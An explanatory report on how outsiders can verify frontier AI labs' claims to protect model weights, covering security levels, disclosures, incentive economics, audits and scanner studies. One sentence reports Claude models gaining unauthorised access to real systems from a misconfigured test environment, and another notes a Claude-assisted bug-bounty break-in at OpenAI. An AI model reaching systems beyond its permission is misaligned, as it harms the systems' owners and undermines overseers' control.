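# Verifying AI Labs' Security Claims Through Audits, Penetration Tests and Breach Reporting

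## What AI labs claim about their security and what outsiders can see

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models or ones close to them, make public claims about how well they protect those models from theft. They publish these claims in safety frameworks, periodic risk reports and posts on their websites. Legislators, customers and the public have little else to go on, because the systems are private and the details of their defences are secret. Verifying a claim means finding evidence that the protection exists and would stop the attackers people fear. That evidence must come from someone other than the company or from a record the company cannot secretly alter. For frontier labs, the most feared attackers are state hackers, who belong to an intelligence or military service or to a group working for one.

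Much of the evidence about AI labs' security comes from the labs themselves. Unlike defence contractors and nuclear plants, they mostly have not had decades of outside security checks.

### Model weights and who bears the loss

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that computes with them. Setting the weights is the expensive part. The Israeli news story *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) reports that the labs invest billions of dollars in developing their models. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's oversight and without some of its safeguards.

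Many of those safeguards sit outside the weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, points out that Anthropic's 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights. Anthropic lets only invited organisations use Mythos 5, because it is skilled at attacking computer systems. It offers Fable 5 to the public with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

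If a hostile intelligence service stole an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, the main victims would be the hospitals, banks and ministries attacked through the software they run. The lab would lose part of its lead over competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

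Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for American legislation, classes unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" and defines catastrophic risk by significant death, injury or damage. Labs have their own reasons to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable property. But when a lab compares the price of another safeguard with the loss it might prevent, its accounts include only the lab's own share of that loss.

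Labs also hold secrets other than model weights that are worth stealing. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threatened cryptographic systems now in use. American officials added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, an adversary who stole the discoveries could in theory read encrypted Western data it had already collected. Here too, a security failure at the lab would harm the owners of the data.

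### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the strongest class of attacker that a lab's protection would probably stop, whether the attack was digital or physical.

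| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in operations to which they give top priority |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for policy. A criminal gang wants a return on its time, so it will usually move on to an easier victim. An intelligence service can spend a year on one target, recruit or threaten an employee, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. Its staff also don't have to fear arrest at home.

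Protection against that kind of attacker is expensive, and the measures it requires could slow the development of new models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports some of these measures as listed by Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both companies handle security. The measures include cutting systems off from external networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and narrowing employees' access.

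A rating on the scale predicts how a lab's defenses would fare against attackers, and the public has seldom seen attacks of the kind the upper levels cover. Two competent assessors can therefore disagree about the same lab, and one who has never been inside it has to guess at many of the facts that determine its rating.

### What the labs publish

In a safety framework, a lab states which capabilities it would regard as dangerous and what protections, usually including security against theft, it will have in place when a model reaches them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated such frameworks by mid-2026, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none. Its reviewers complained that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.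 All five companies except xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold.

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal, so its documents are a fair test of how much outsiders can learn from disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, provides for risk reports and includes rules on redactions and external review. Anthropic published its second such report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. It is 186 pages long and has an appendix on the security of model weights.

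According to ai.rud.is, that appendix says Anthropic designs its current protections, called ASL-3, to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together novel "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. It expects the problem to grow because new computing sites come online with uneven security, models improve faster than defences, and each legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities that it closes off makes theft more attractive.

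Anthropic's admission that a determined state could steal from it deserves more weight than a boast would, because a company gains little by telling customers and foreign intelligence services that it is vulnerable. Its remark about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic, like regulators, cannot inspect its competitors' systems, and the remark makes its own shortfall look normal.

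The appendix also lists ten controls. They include limits on outbound bandwidth, which slow the copying of a file as large as a frontier model, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Only approved programs may run on protected machines, and privileged staff must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them, without indicating which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some exception or weakness, but not whether it is trivial. They could not tell, for example, if the two-person rule had a gap for automated accounts.

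Anthropic has reasonable grounds for withholding such things. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the information relevant to the company's safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead offered deep access to selected evaluators, starting with employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. That may greatly improve what outsiders know about the company's risks in general. The August report received less scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi was moderately reassured by the report, on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which any reader without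 access also has to presume.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal's account of the story, that level would keep out criminal groups without state backing but would not reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Rosen told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this level was itself well below what defence against China would need. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the labs' spending on security did not match their talk of danger and that the law should compel them to do more.

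Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

The objection is serious. Without access, a reviewer can read published policies, talk to current and former staff, and examine whatever the company exposes to the internet. These methods can reveal a missing control, but they can't establish how many accounts can reach the weights or whether an alarm would sound if one of those accounts began copying them. Such a review could overstate or understate a company's security, and Anthropic did not specify in its complaint which way this one erred.

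Anthropic concedes the point about states in its own August report, so nobody in the dispute claims that the company meets SL4. They disagree only about whether it fully reaches SL3, which may depend partly on how insiders are treated. RAND's SL3 includes insiders among the attackers a lab must stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, so a lab could fully meet that standard and still fall short of RAND's, depending on how many employees, contractors and cloud-provider staff the word covers. The published rating for OpenAI rests on the two unnamed people and on Rosen.

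EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) makes clear that the security level describes the lab, not how dangerous its models are. A company could stay at SL3 for two years while the models it guards became far more dangerous, which would increase the public's exposure without changing the rating.

### Ratings made from public documents

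The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is a more systematic outside assessment, covering nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven researchers and governance experts graded each company on evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The evidence was public material and a survey that the companies filled in themselves. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Of its 34 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing policies, and the rest cover external testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. No indicator title refers to protecting model weights, although a reviewer could consider this when grading how a framework treats risks.

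As a guide to security, the index mostly measures how much a company has written down and how willing it is to answer questions. That has some value, since outsiders can't hold a lab to commitments it hasn't published. But the institute attributes Anthropic's lead partly to its transparency, and a company with excellent security that disclosed little would score badly. The institute also found that the reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct, which made stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice.

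### Promises, effort and breaches

People arguing about whether a lab is "secure" tend to confuse what it has promised, how hard it is trying, and whether anyone has broken in. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

A promise is the easiest kind of security claim to examine because the lab publishes it. Anthropic promises to protect against criminals, activists and corporate spies. If a foreign intelligence service stole its model weights using a new chain of zero-day exploits, that would not break the promise.

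Effort means the money, staff time and speed that a lab gives up to be harder to break into. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own effort in unusually concrete terms. From early April, its security team led a company-wide push that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams paused most new features. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

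Pausing products is a real sacrifice, and thousands of customers would notice if Anthropic had invented the pause. Its other claims are harder to use as evidence because it did not publish how many accounts had standing access before the reduction, how many still have it, or how the 150 engineers were divided among the three purposes. Even a real effort can overlook risks. Anthropic says this one missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and in July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment.

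News reports of breaches are easy to misread. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a Claude model. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) adds that the attempt was part of a bug-hunting program, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The incident is therefore evidence that OpenAI had a weakness and was making some effort to find such flaws.

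In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors did not take the model's weights, so Anthropic still controlled the model and could close the route within hours of learning about it. It could not have recalled a stolen copy. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

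A record with no known breaches is even weaker evidence. It can mean that the defences held, that nobody capable tried to break in, that the lab missed a breach, or that it noticed one and kept quiet, as OpenAI did for about a year after an intruder reached its internal messages in 2023. Evidence can also come from third-party audits, government assessments of contractors, penetration tests and mock attacks, breach reports, whistleblowers, lawsuits over false claims, access logs, signed records from chips, and the terms on which insurers offer cover. Researchers have proposed a scale of assurance levels for third-party audits.

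## Why a regulator cannot observe security effort

A regulator can ask a lab for its security budget, how many security engineers it employs and a list of its controls. It is much harder to find out whether those engineers are closing the gaps that matter, or whether managers grant exceptions when a training run is late. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. One party's effort affects another's losses, but the other party cannot see that effort. A car insurer has similar difficulty observing how carefully a customer drives.

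The usual remedy is to tie penalties or rewards to a visible signal that tends to go with effort. For an AI lab, this could be an audit result, a mock attack result or a breach. The signal's usefulness depends on how much more often careless labs get bad results than careful ones do.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a lab chooses each year between low and high security effort. High effort costs the lab an extra C but makes theft less likely, which saves it an expected S on its own losses. The regulator cannot see which level the lab chose. It sees only a signal, and it fines the lab F if the signal is bad. The chance of a bad signal is *a* if effort was low and *b* if effort was high.

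Switching to high effort costs the lab C − S after counting its own savings, and it lowers the lab's expected fines from *a* × F to *b* × F. A lab that minimises its expected costs will make the switch if

F × (*a* − *b*) ≥ C − S

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler condition for companies that hold personal data: they comply if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the fine plus other losses. This condition leaves out the possibility that a compliant company gets a bad result, which matters a lot in security because skilled testers often break into well-defended companies too.

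As an invented example, suppose high effort costs a lab $200 million a year more than low effort and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. A theft costs society $20 billion in total, of which the lab bears $1 billion. High effort therefore saves society an expected $1.2 billion a year, six times its cost. But the lab's own expected saving is only 6% of $1 billion, or $60 million. Expected fines have to make up the $140 million difference to give the lab a financial reason to make the effort.

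The table compares three signals the regulator might use. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, and a bad result means the testers succeeded. In a checklist audit, an assessor compares the lab's controls with a list. The third signal is an actual theft. This generously assumes that somebody discovers every theft.

| Signal | Bad after low effort | Bad after high effort | Fine needed | Average yearly fines for a high-effort lab |
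|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | 90% | 40% | $280 million | $112 million |
| Checklist audit | 20% | 10% | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| Theft | 10% | 4% | $2.33 billion | $93 million |

The penetration test requires only a fifth of the fine that the checklist audit does, even though it fails 40% of careful labs, because the gap in failure rates between careless and careful labs is 50 percentage points instead of 10. An audit that nearly every lab passes gives the regulator very little information, even if it rarely fails a careful lab. Reported breaches could be worse still, because a careless lab may never notice an intruder. A fine for reporting one could therefore fall mainly on the labs that monitor their systems well.

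In this model, if the fine works, every lab chooses high effort, so every lab that fails the test and pays $280 million was careful. A regulator that understood this would be tempted to waive the fines, but labs that expected a waiver would stop making the effort. The regulator therefore has to commit to fining labs it believes were careful. It could soften this by paying every lab a flat $112 million a year, which would cover a careful lab's average fines without changing the incentive to choose high effort, though a legislature might object.

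### The value of a noisy signal

A regulator with a good penetration test may still have reason to keep the checklist audit. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent according to an outcome *x* and could also take account of a second signal *y*. The paper proves that a contract using *y* can make both parties better off if and only if *y* adds information about the agent's effort.

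The signal *y* is informative if it provides information about effort that *x* does not. Suppose *f*(*x*, *y*, *e*) is the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together when effort is *e*. If *f* can be written as *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *e*), the factor containing *y* does not depend on effort, so *y* adds nothing to what *x* already shows about effort. Otherwise *y* is informative, and the contract should use it, however noisy it is, if it costs nothing to obtain and administer.

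Suppose that, for a given level of effort, the invented lab's audit and penetration test results are independent. A low-effort lab fails both 18% of the time and a high-effort lab 4% of the time. If the regulator fines only labs that fail both, it needs a fine of $1 billion, but a high-effort lab pays an average of $40 million a year in fines instead of $112 million. Adding the weak audit makes a fine from bad luck alone less likely, which matters if the lab dislikes risk, as the agent in Holmstrom's model does.

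Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can find out whether the repairman maintained the part that failed, the contract should pay him more when he did not. The equivalent for a lab would be an investigation of how an intruder got in. An attack through a zero-day is weaker evidence of carelessness than one through a flaw the lab had left unpatched for six months.

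*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as influential in insurance and regulation, and as widely regarded as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard. But Holmstrom pointed out that his theorem does not establish how valuable a signal is, which matters when signals cost money. An informative audit can therefore still be a poor use of a regulator's budget.

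Real audits can also be much less informative than they look. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND comparison of seven American security regimes, describes evaluations of the scanning tools used to check companies' compliance with the payment-card industry's rules. Some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, and companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. If a scanner misses the flaws that distinguish careless firms from careful ones, *a* and *b* get closer together and the fine needed rises without limit.

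### Effort moves to what is measured

So far the lab has decided only how much effort to make, but in practice it also chooses how to divide that effort among tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who divide their attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

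In their model, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities that compete for the agent's time become harder to measure. It can even be best to pay a fixed wage and ignore a good measure of output.

A lab under a checklist audit faces the same temptation. Suppose it could hire consultants to write policies, tidy records and coach staff for interviews, cutting its chance of failing from 20% to 10% but leaving the chance of theft at 10%. With a fine of $1.4 billion, this would save the lab $140 million a year in expected fines, as much as real effort would. Any preparation costing less than $140 million would therefore be the cheapest choice, and the regulator would see audit results typical of a careful lab.

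A penetration test is harder to fake, because the lab has to stop the testers. But it too covers only some routes of attack. If the testers always attack over the internet, a lab has reason to move staff from vetting employees and suppliers to strengthening its internet-facing systems. This would make those systems more secure, but it would be of limited use against an intelligence service that recruits an engineer.

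Measurement can still be useful. The distortion depends on tasks competing for the same people and money, and some security measures protect against several threats at once. For example, reducing the number of accounts that can reach the weights hinders both outside hackers and disloyal employees. A regulator could also vary what it tests without warning, so that preparing for the test would be more like preparing for an attack.

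Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that a principal can restrict the activities that compete with a hard-to-measure task, instead of rewarding the task itself. Anthropic's pause on most new product features was such a restriction. It freed up engineers' time but couldn't guarantee that they would use it well.

### How often to inspect

The fines in the table are based on the regulator examining every lab every year. If it examined a random half of them, the $280 million fine would have to double. The regulator may also change how often it inspects once it sees how labs behave. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules.

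*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer had complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If every passenger paid, the operator would save money by checking nobody, but then passengers would have no reason to pay. Both sides therefore behave unpredictably. In equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, which leaves passengers indifferent between paying and dodging. The share who dodge equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, which leaves the operator indifferent between checking and not checking. With an invented fare of €3, fine of €60 and cost of €1.20 per check, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2% dodge the fare.

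*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's behaviour depends on the other side's gains and losses. This leads to a prediction called the paradox of penalties. If the inspector gains nothing from a larger fine, raising the fine makes inspections rarer but does not change the rate of violations. Munich's operator keeps the fines, so in Avenhaus's model a larger fine does reduce dodging. A security regulator whose fines went to the treasury would be closer to the paradoxical case.

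*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the oversight of AI systems, reports that inspectors in laboratory studies relax when punishments rise, but that offenders respond to punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred violations. The paradox is therefore a poor reason to give up fines, though it does support protecting the inspection budget when they rise.

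A regulator can do better by committing itself in advance. Avenhaus considers arms-control inspections that sometimes produce false alarms. Without such a commitment, the inspected state cheats some of the time. If the inspector moves first by credibly announcing how it will inspect, including how many false alarms it will tolerate, it can choose a level at which the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state complies. But in Andreozzi's *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (2004), where the inspector also moves first, giving it stronger incentives to enforce the law increases violations.

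Regulators need staff to make a threat of inspection credible, and they do not always have enough. Mitch and colleagues report that the US office that enforces security rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and had only 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. A company that knows this will take any threat of inspection less seriously.

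Even a well-staffed inspector sees only part of a lab's security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular deficient control is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. The paper recommends concentrating on the controls most likely to be deficient and using automated checks to improve detection. Three years may be a tolerable wait for personal data, but the low-effort lab in the invented example has a 27% chance of losing its weights in that time, and no later audit can get them back.

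### Fines that a lab cannot pay

In theory, a large enough fine could make up for almost any weakness in inspection. Holmstrom observed that even a tiny chance of a check is enough if the check reveals effort precisely and penalties can be high. But a company can't lose more than it has, which limits how much a fine can deter it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people and companies behave when they could owe more than they own. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage and spend too little on its safety, because the company could never pay more than $100 million.

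Suppose a regulator could take at most $500 million from the invented lab. The checklist audit's $1.4 billion fine would then deter the lab no more than a $500 million fine. It would give the lab a reason to spend at most $50 million on effort, which is less than the $140 million shortfall. The penetration test's $280 million fine would still work. For this lab, the regulator needs a signal that separates low from high effort by at least 28 percentage points, because no fine the lab could pay would make a weaker signal sufficient. A legal cap on fines has the same effect as a shortage of assets, so this limit can apply even to a company as rich as Google.

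The same limit applies to making the lab pay for the harm after a theft. Under strict liability, the lab must pay whether or not it was careful, and the threat works only if it can pay at least $2.33 billion on top of its own loss. Shavell showed that a negligence rule, which charges only those who took too little care, gives a stronger incentive because anyone who takes enough care owes nothing. In the example, $1.4 billion would then be enough. But a court applying that rule has to establish how careful the lab was, so it needs the same evidence that the regulator lacked.

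Shavell also considered requiring companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, extending liability to others who can control them, regulating safety directly, and threatening individuals with prison. Each has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance can make matters worse if insurers, like the regulator, cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, because a fully insured company would then have no financial reason to take care. Direct regulation avoids the need for enormous fines if a lab must meet the requirements before it may operate, but somebody still has to check that it meets them.

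Pommey (2026) shows that how penalties are divided among those responsible for safety can also matter when they cannot pay in full, an exception to the standard result that the division is irrelevant. A regulator therefore cannot rely on fining a head of security instead of the company that sets the security budget.

### Labs' own reasons to guard their models

All of this assumes that labs would otherwise do too little on security. Mitch and colleagues set out the opposing view: labs want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several have published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to carry them out. On this view, a regulator does not need to observe labs' effort because they will make it out of self-interest.

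In the example, high effort pays for itself once a theft would cost the lab $3.33 billion, since 6% of that is $200 million. A loss that large is quite possible for a company that has spent billions on a model, particularly if a competitor sold access to the stolen copy. The $1 billion figure may be too low, in which case the lab would need no fine.

Commercial self-interest is a good reason to expect labs to protect their weights against criminals and corporate spies, but a weaker reason to expect them to protect against states. A lab whose weights are stolen still has its model and can go on selling it. If an intelligence service quietly uses its copy for its own hacking, the lab may lose no customers, and the theft may never become public and damage the lab's reputation.

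The gap also reopens as security improves. Suppose a lab would lose $5 billion in a theft, which is enough to make it choose high effort unprompted. If spending another $500 million a year would cut the chance of theft from 4% to 1%, the measure would be worth taking for society, which would save an expected $600 million. But the lab would save only $150 million, so it would decline if left to itself. A lab can thus have good reason to spend heavily on security and still spend much less than would be best for everyone else.

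Competition lowers the point at which a lab stops investing in security. Mitch and colleagues argue that labs racing one another may see security as slowing development, and may invest less if they believe their rivals are doing the same. A lab that would accept a slower schedule if everyone did has little reason to slow down first, and it can't observe its rivals' effort any better than the regulator can.

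## Third-party audits

A lab can let a third-party auditor observe some of its security effort directly. The auditor checks the lab's claims using systems, records and staff that the public cannot reach, then reports a conclusion. Companies already open their accounts to financial auditors in this way. The value of the conclusion depends on what the auditor examined and who chose and paid the auditor.

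### How a security audit works

The lab and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope, meaning the systems, sites and period it will cover. A lab may keep copies of its weights on training clusters, on the servers that run the model for customers and on research machines. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a company may defend its public interface well while leaving its stored weights and internal code comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the interface could write an accurate and favourable report without checking the systems a thief would target.

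Auditors also need a standard, meaning a set of requirements to compare the lab with. "Two people must approve access to the weights" is easy to check, whereas "access is appropriately restricted" leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. According to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted criteria are yet detailed enough for frontier AI, so auditors have to draw on regulations, general security standards and the lab's own promises. An audit against a lab's own promises is limited by what the lab promised. Even a perfect result against Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, would not show how well the company could withstand an attack by a state.

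The auditor then gathers evidence. For the two-person rule, this could mean reading the policy, asking engineers how approvals work, inspecting past approvals, or trying to open the weights with only one approval. The policy shows that the rule was written down, but not that anyone follows it. If the attempt with one approval fails, the auditor knows the control worked at least on the day of the test.

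A large lab may grant thousands of access permissions a year, so auditors usually examine a sample. Suppose 2% of the permissions broke the rules and the auditor picked 25 at random. The chance that all 25 would look fine is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. With a sample of 60, it falls to about 30%. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a control generally works, but a poor way to find a rare and serious exception. If one forgotten account among 1,000 can copy the weights, a sample of 25 accounts has a 2.5% chance of including it. A program that checks every account would do better, provided the lab's records are complete.

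The auditor's opinion is clean if the auditor found no important failures, qualified if it makes an exception for some part of the work, and adverse if the company did not meet the standard. An auditor who could not get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors can give "limited" assurance, which roughly means they noticed nothing wrong, or "reasonable" assurance, which is more confident and rests on more work. The company normally sees a draft report so it can correct factual errors, and outsiders often get only a summary or a redacted version.

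### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

Business customers often ask technology suppliers for one of two credentials. One is SOC 2, a report that an accounting firm writes under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system, and the auditor assesses its controls against criteria for security, plus optional ones for matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year. SOC 2 is an auditor's opinion with a list of tests and exceptions, though people call it a certificate, and a company can have a report that lists serious exceptions, meaning controls that failed the auditor's tests.

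ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation assesses its own risks, decides how to treat them, and explains which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it has left out. A certification body checks this work and issues a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the body visits yearly in between.

Either credential is evidence that a company has basic security practices, including a person in charge of security and procedures for reviewing access, closing the accounts of people who leave and responding to incidents. A Type 2 report also shows that an outsider has tested the controls over time. It would be worrying if a lab with a frontier model could not obtain either credential.

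But neither standard sets specific requirements for model weights or specifies which attackers the defences must stop. The audit's scope may cover the product customers buy but leave out the research clusters. Under ISO 27001, management also decides how much risk to accept, and could reasonably decide that resisting a major intelligence service costs too much. A lab at SL2 could therefore hold the same credentials as a lab at SL4, and a regulator who relied on those credentials could not tell the two apart.

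The accounting institute has begun to adapt SOC 2 to AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of the agents, which are repeated every quarter. Customers could learn more from this about how an agent behaves, but that is a separate question from whether somebody can copy the model behind it.

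### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit of an AI company justifies. Higher levels require more time and access, and auditors rely less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to the model through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
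| AAL-2 | Months | Extensive internal documents, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
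| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, signed records from chips, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe the audit, so a lab with terrible security could still receive an AAL-3 report if the auditors established that with great confidence. A full description of a lab's security would need two ratings, such as SL3 for the defences and AAL-2 for the evidence. If Anthropic is right that RAND had no access to its internal systems, the reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 would not count as audits at any level, because Brundage and colleagues define auditing by its access to non-public information.

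In January 2026 the paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the earliest examples. Most other evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

AAL-1 is a very low minimum for protecting weights. The methods at this level mostly test what a model can do, and the paper's sample conclusion is that three weeks of API access turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An auditor can't learn through an API how many employees can copy the weights. AAL-2 is the first level at which the paper lists basic failures of security controls among the things auditors could detect. The authors expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, given investment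 in methods and in protecting companies' intellectual property. Anthropic has since offered METR employee-like access, which is a step in that direction, but METR specializes in testing models, and an audit of weight security would also need people who know how to defend networks.

The paper calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with early-2026 technology. At AAL-3, the auditor must be able to rule out large training runs that the lab has not disclosed. To do this, the auditor must account for how the lab used its computing power, which is technically hard, and automatically monitor for changes that would make earlier findings out of date. Experts have not agreed on how big a change should trigger a new audit. Auditors also need ways to test a model without seeing its secrets or revealing their tests to the lab. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such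 a system, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models outside normal operations.

AAL-4 auditors would assume that the lab might be cheating or have tampered with the monitoring. They would need logs that nobody could secretly alter, chips that prove what software they ran, and destructive tests on samples of hardware. AAL-4 is meant to provide the degree of confidence that the United States and China would want before relying on an agreement with each other. The paper's guess is that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but it labels both dates uncertain.

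A regulator worried about weight theft could learn a lot from AAL-2 audits without waiting for the top two levels, which mainly add protection against a lab that lies. AAL-2 auditors should often be able to discover that a lab honestly overestimates its defences, or that it neglects them and hasn't hidden this very carefully. The top two levels would matter more if fines were large, because labs would then have a stronger reason to deceive the auditor.

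### Testing the testers of payment-card security

The payment-card industry has required security checks for years, which has let researchers test the companies that perform them. Businesses that take card payments must meet the industry's Data Security Standard. They fill in a questionnaire about their own practices and pass a quarterly remote scan by a commercial company. Only the larger businesses also need a visit from an auditor.

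For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a realistic web shop and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could receive a certificate. The researchers then bought or tried out scans from six companies, four of them on the industry council's approved list. After each scan they fixed only the flaws that the scanner required them to fix, and they rescanned until the shop passed. They then counted the remaining detectable flaws.

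| Scanner | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
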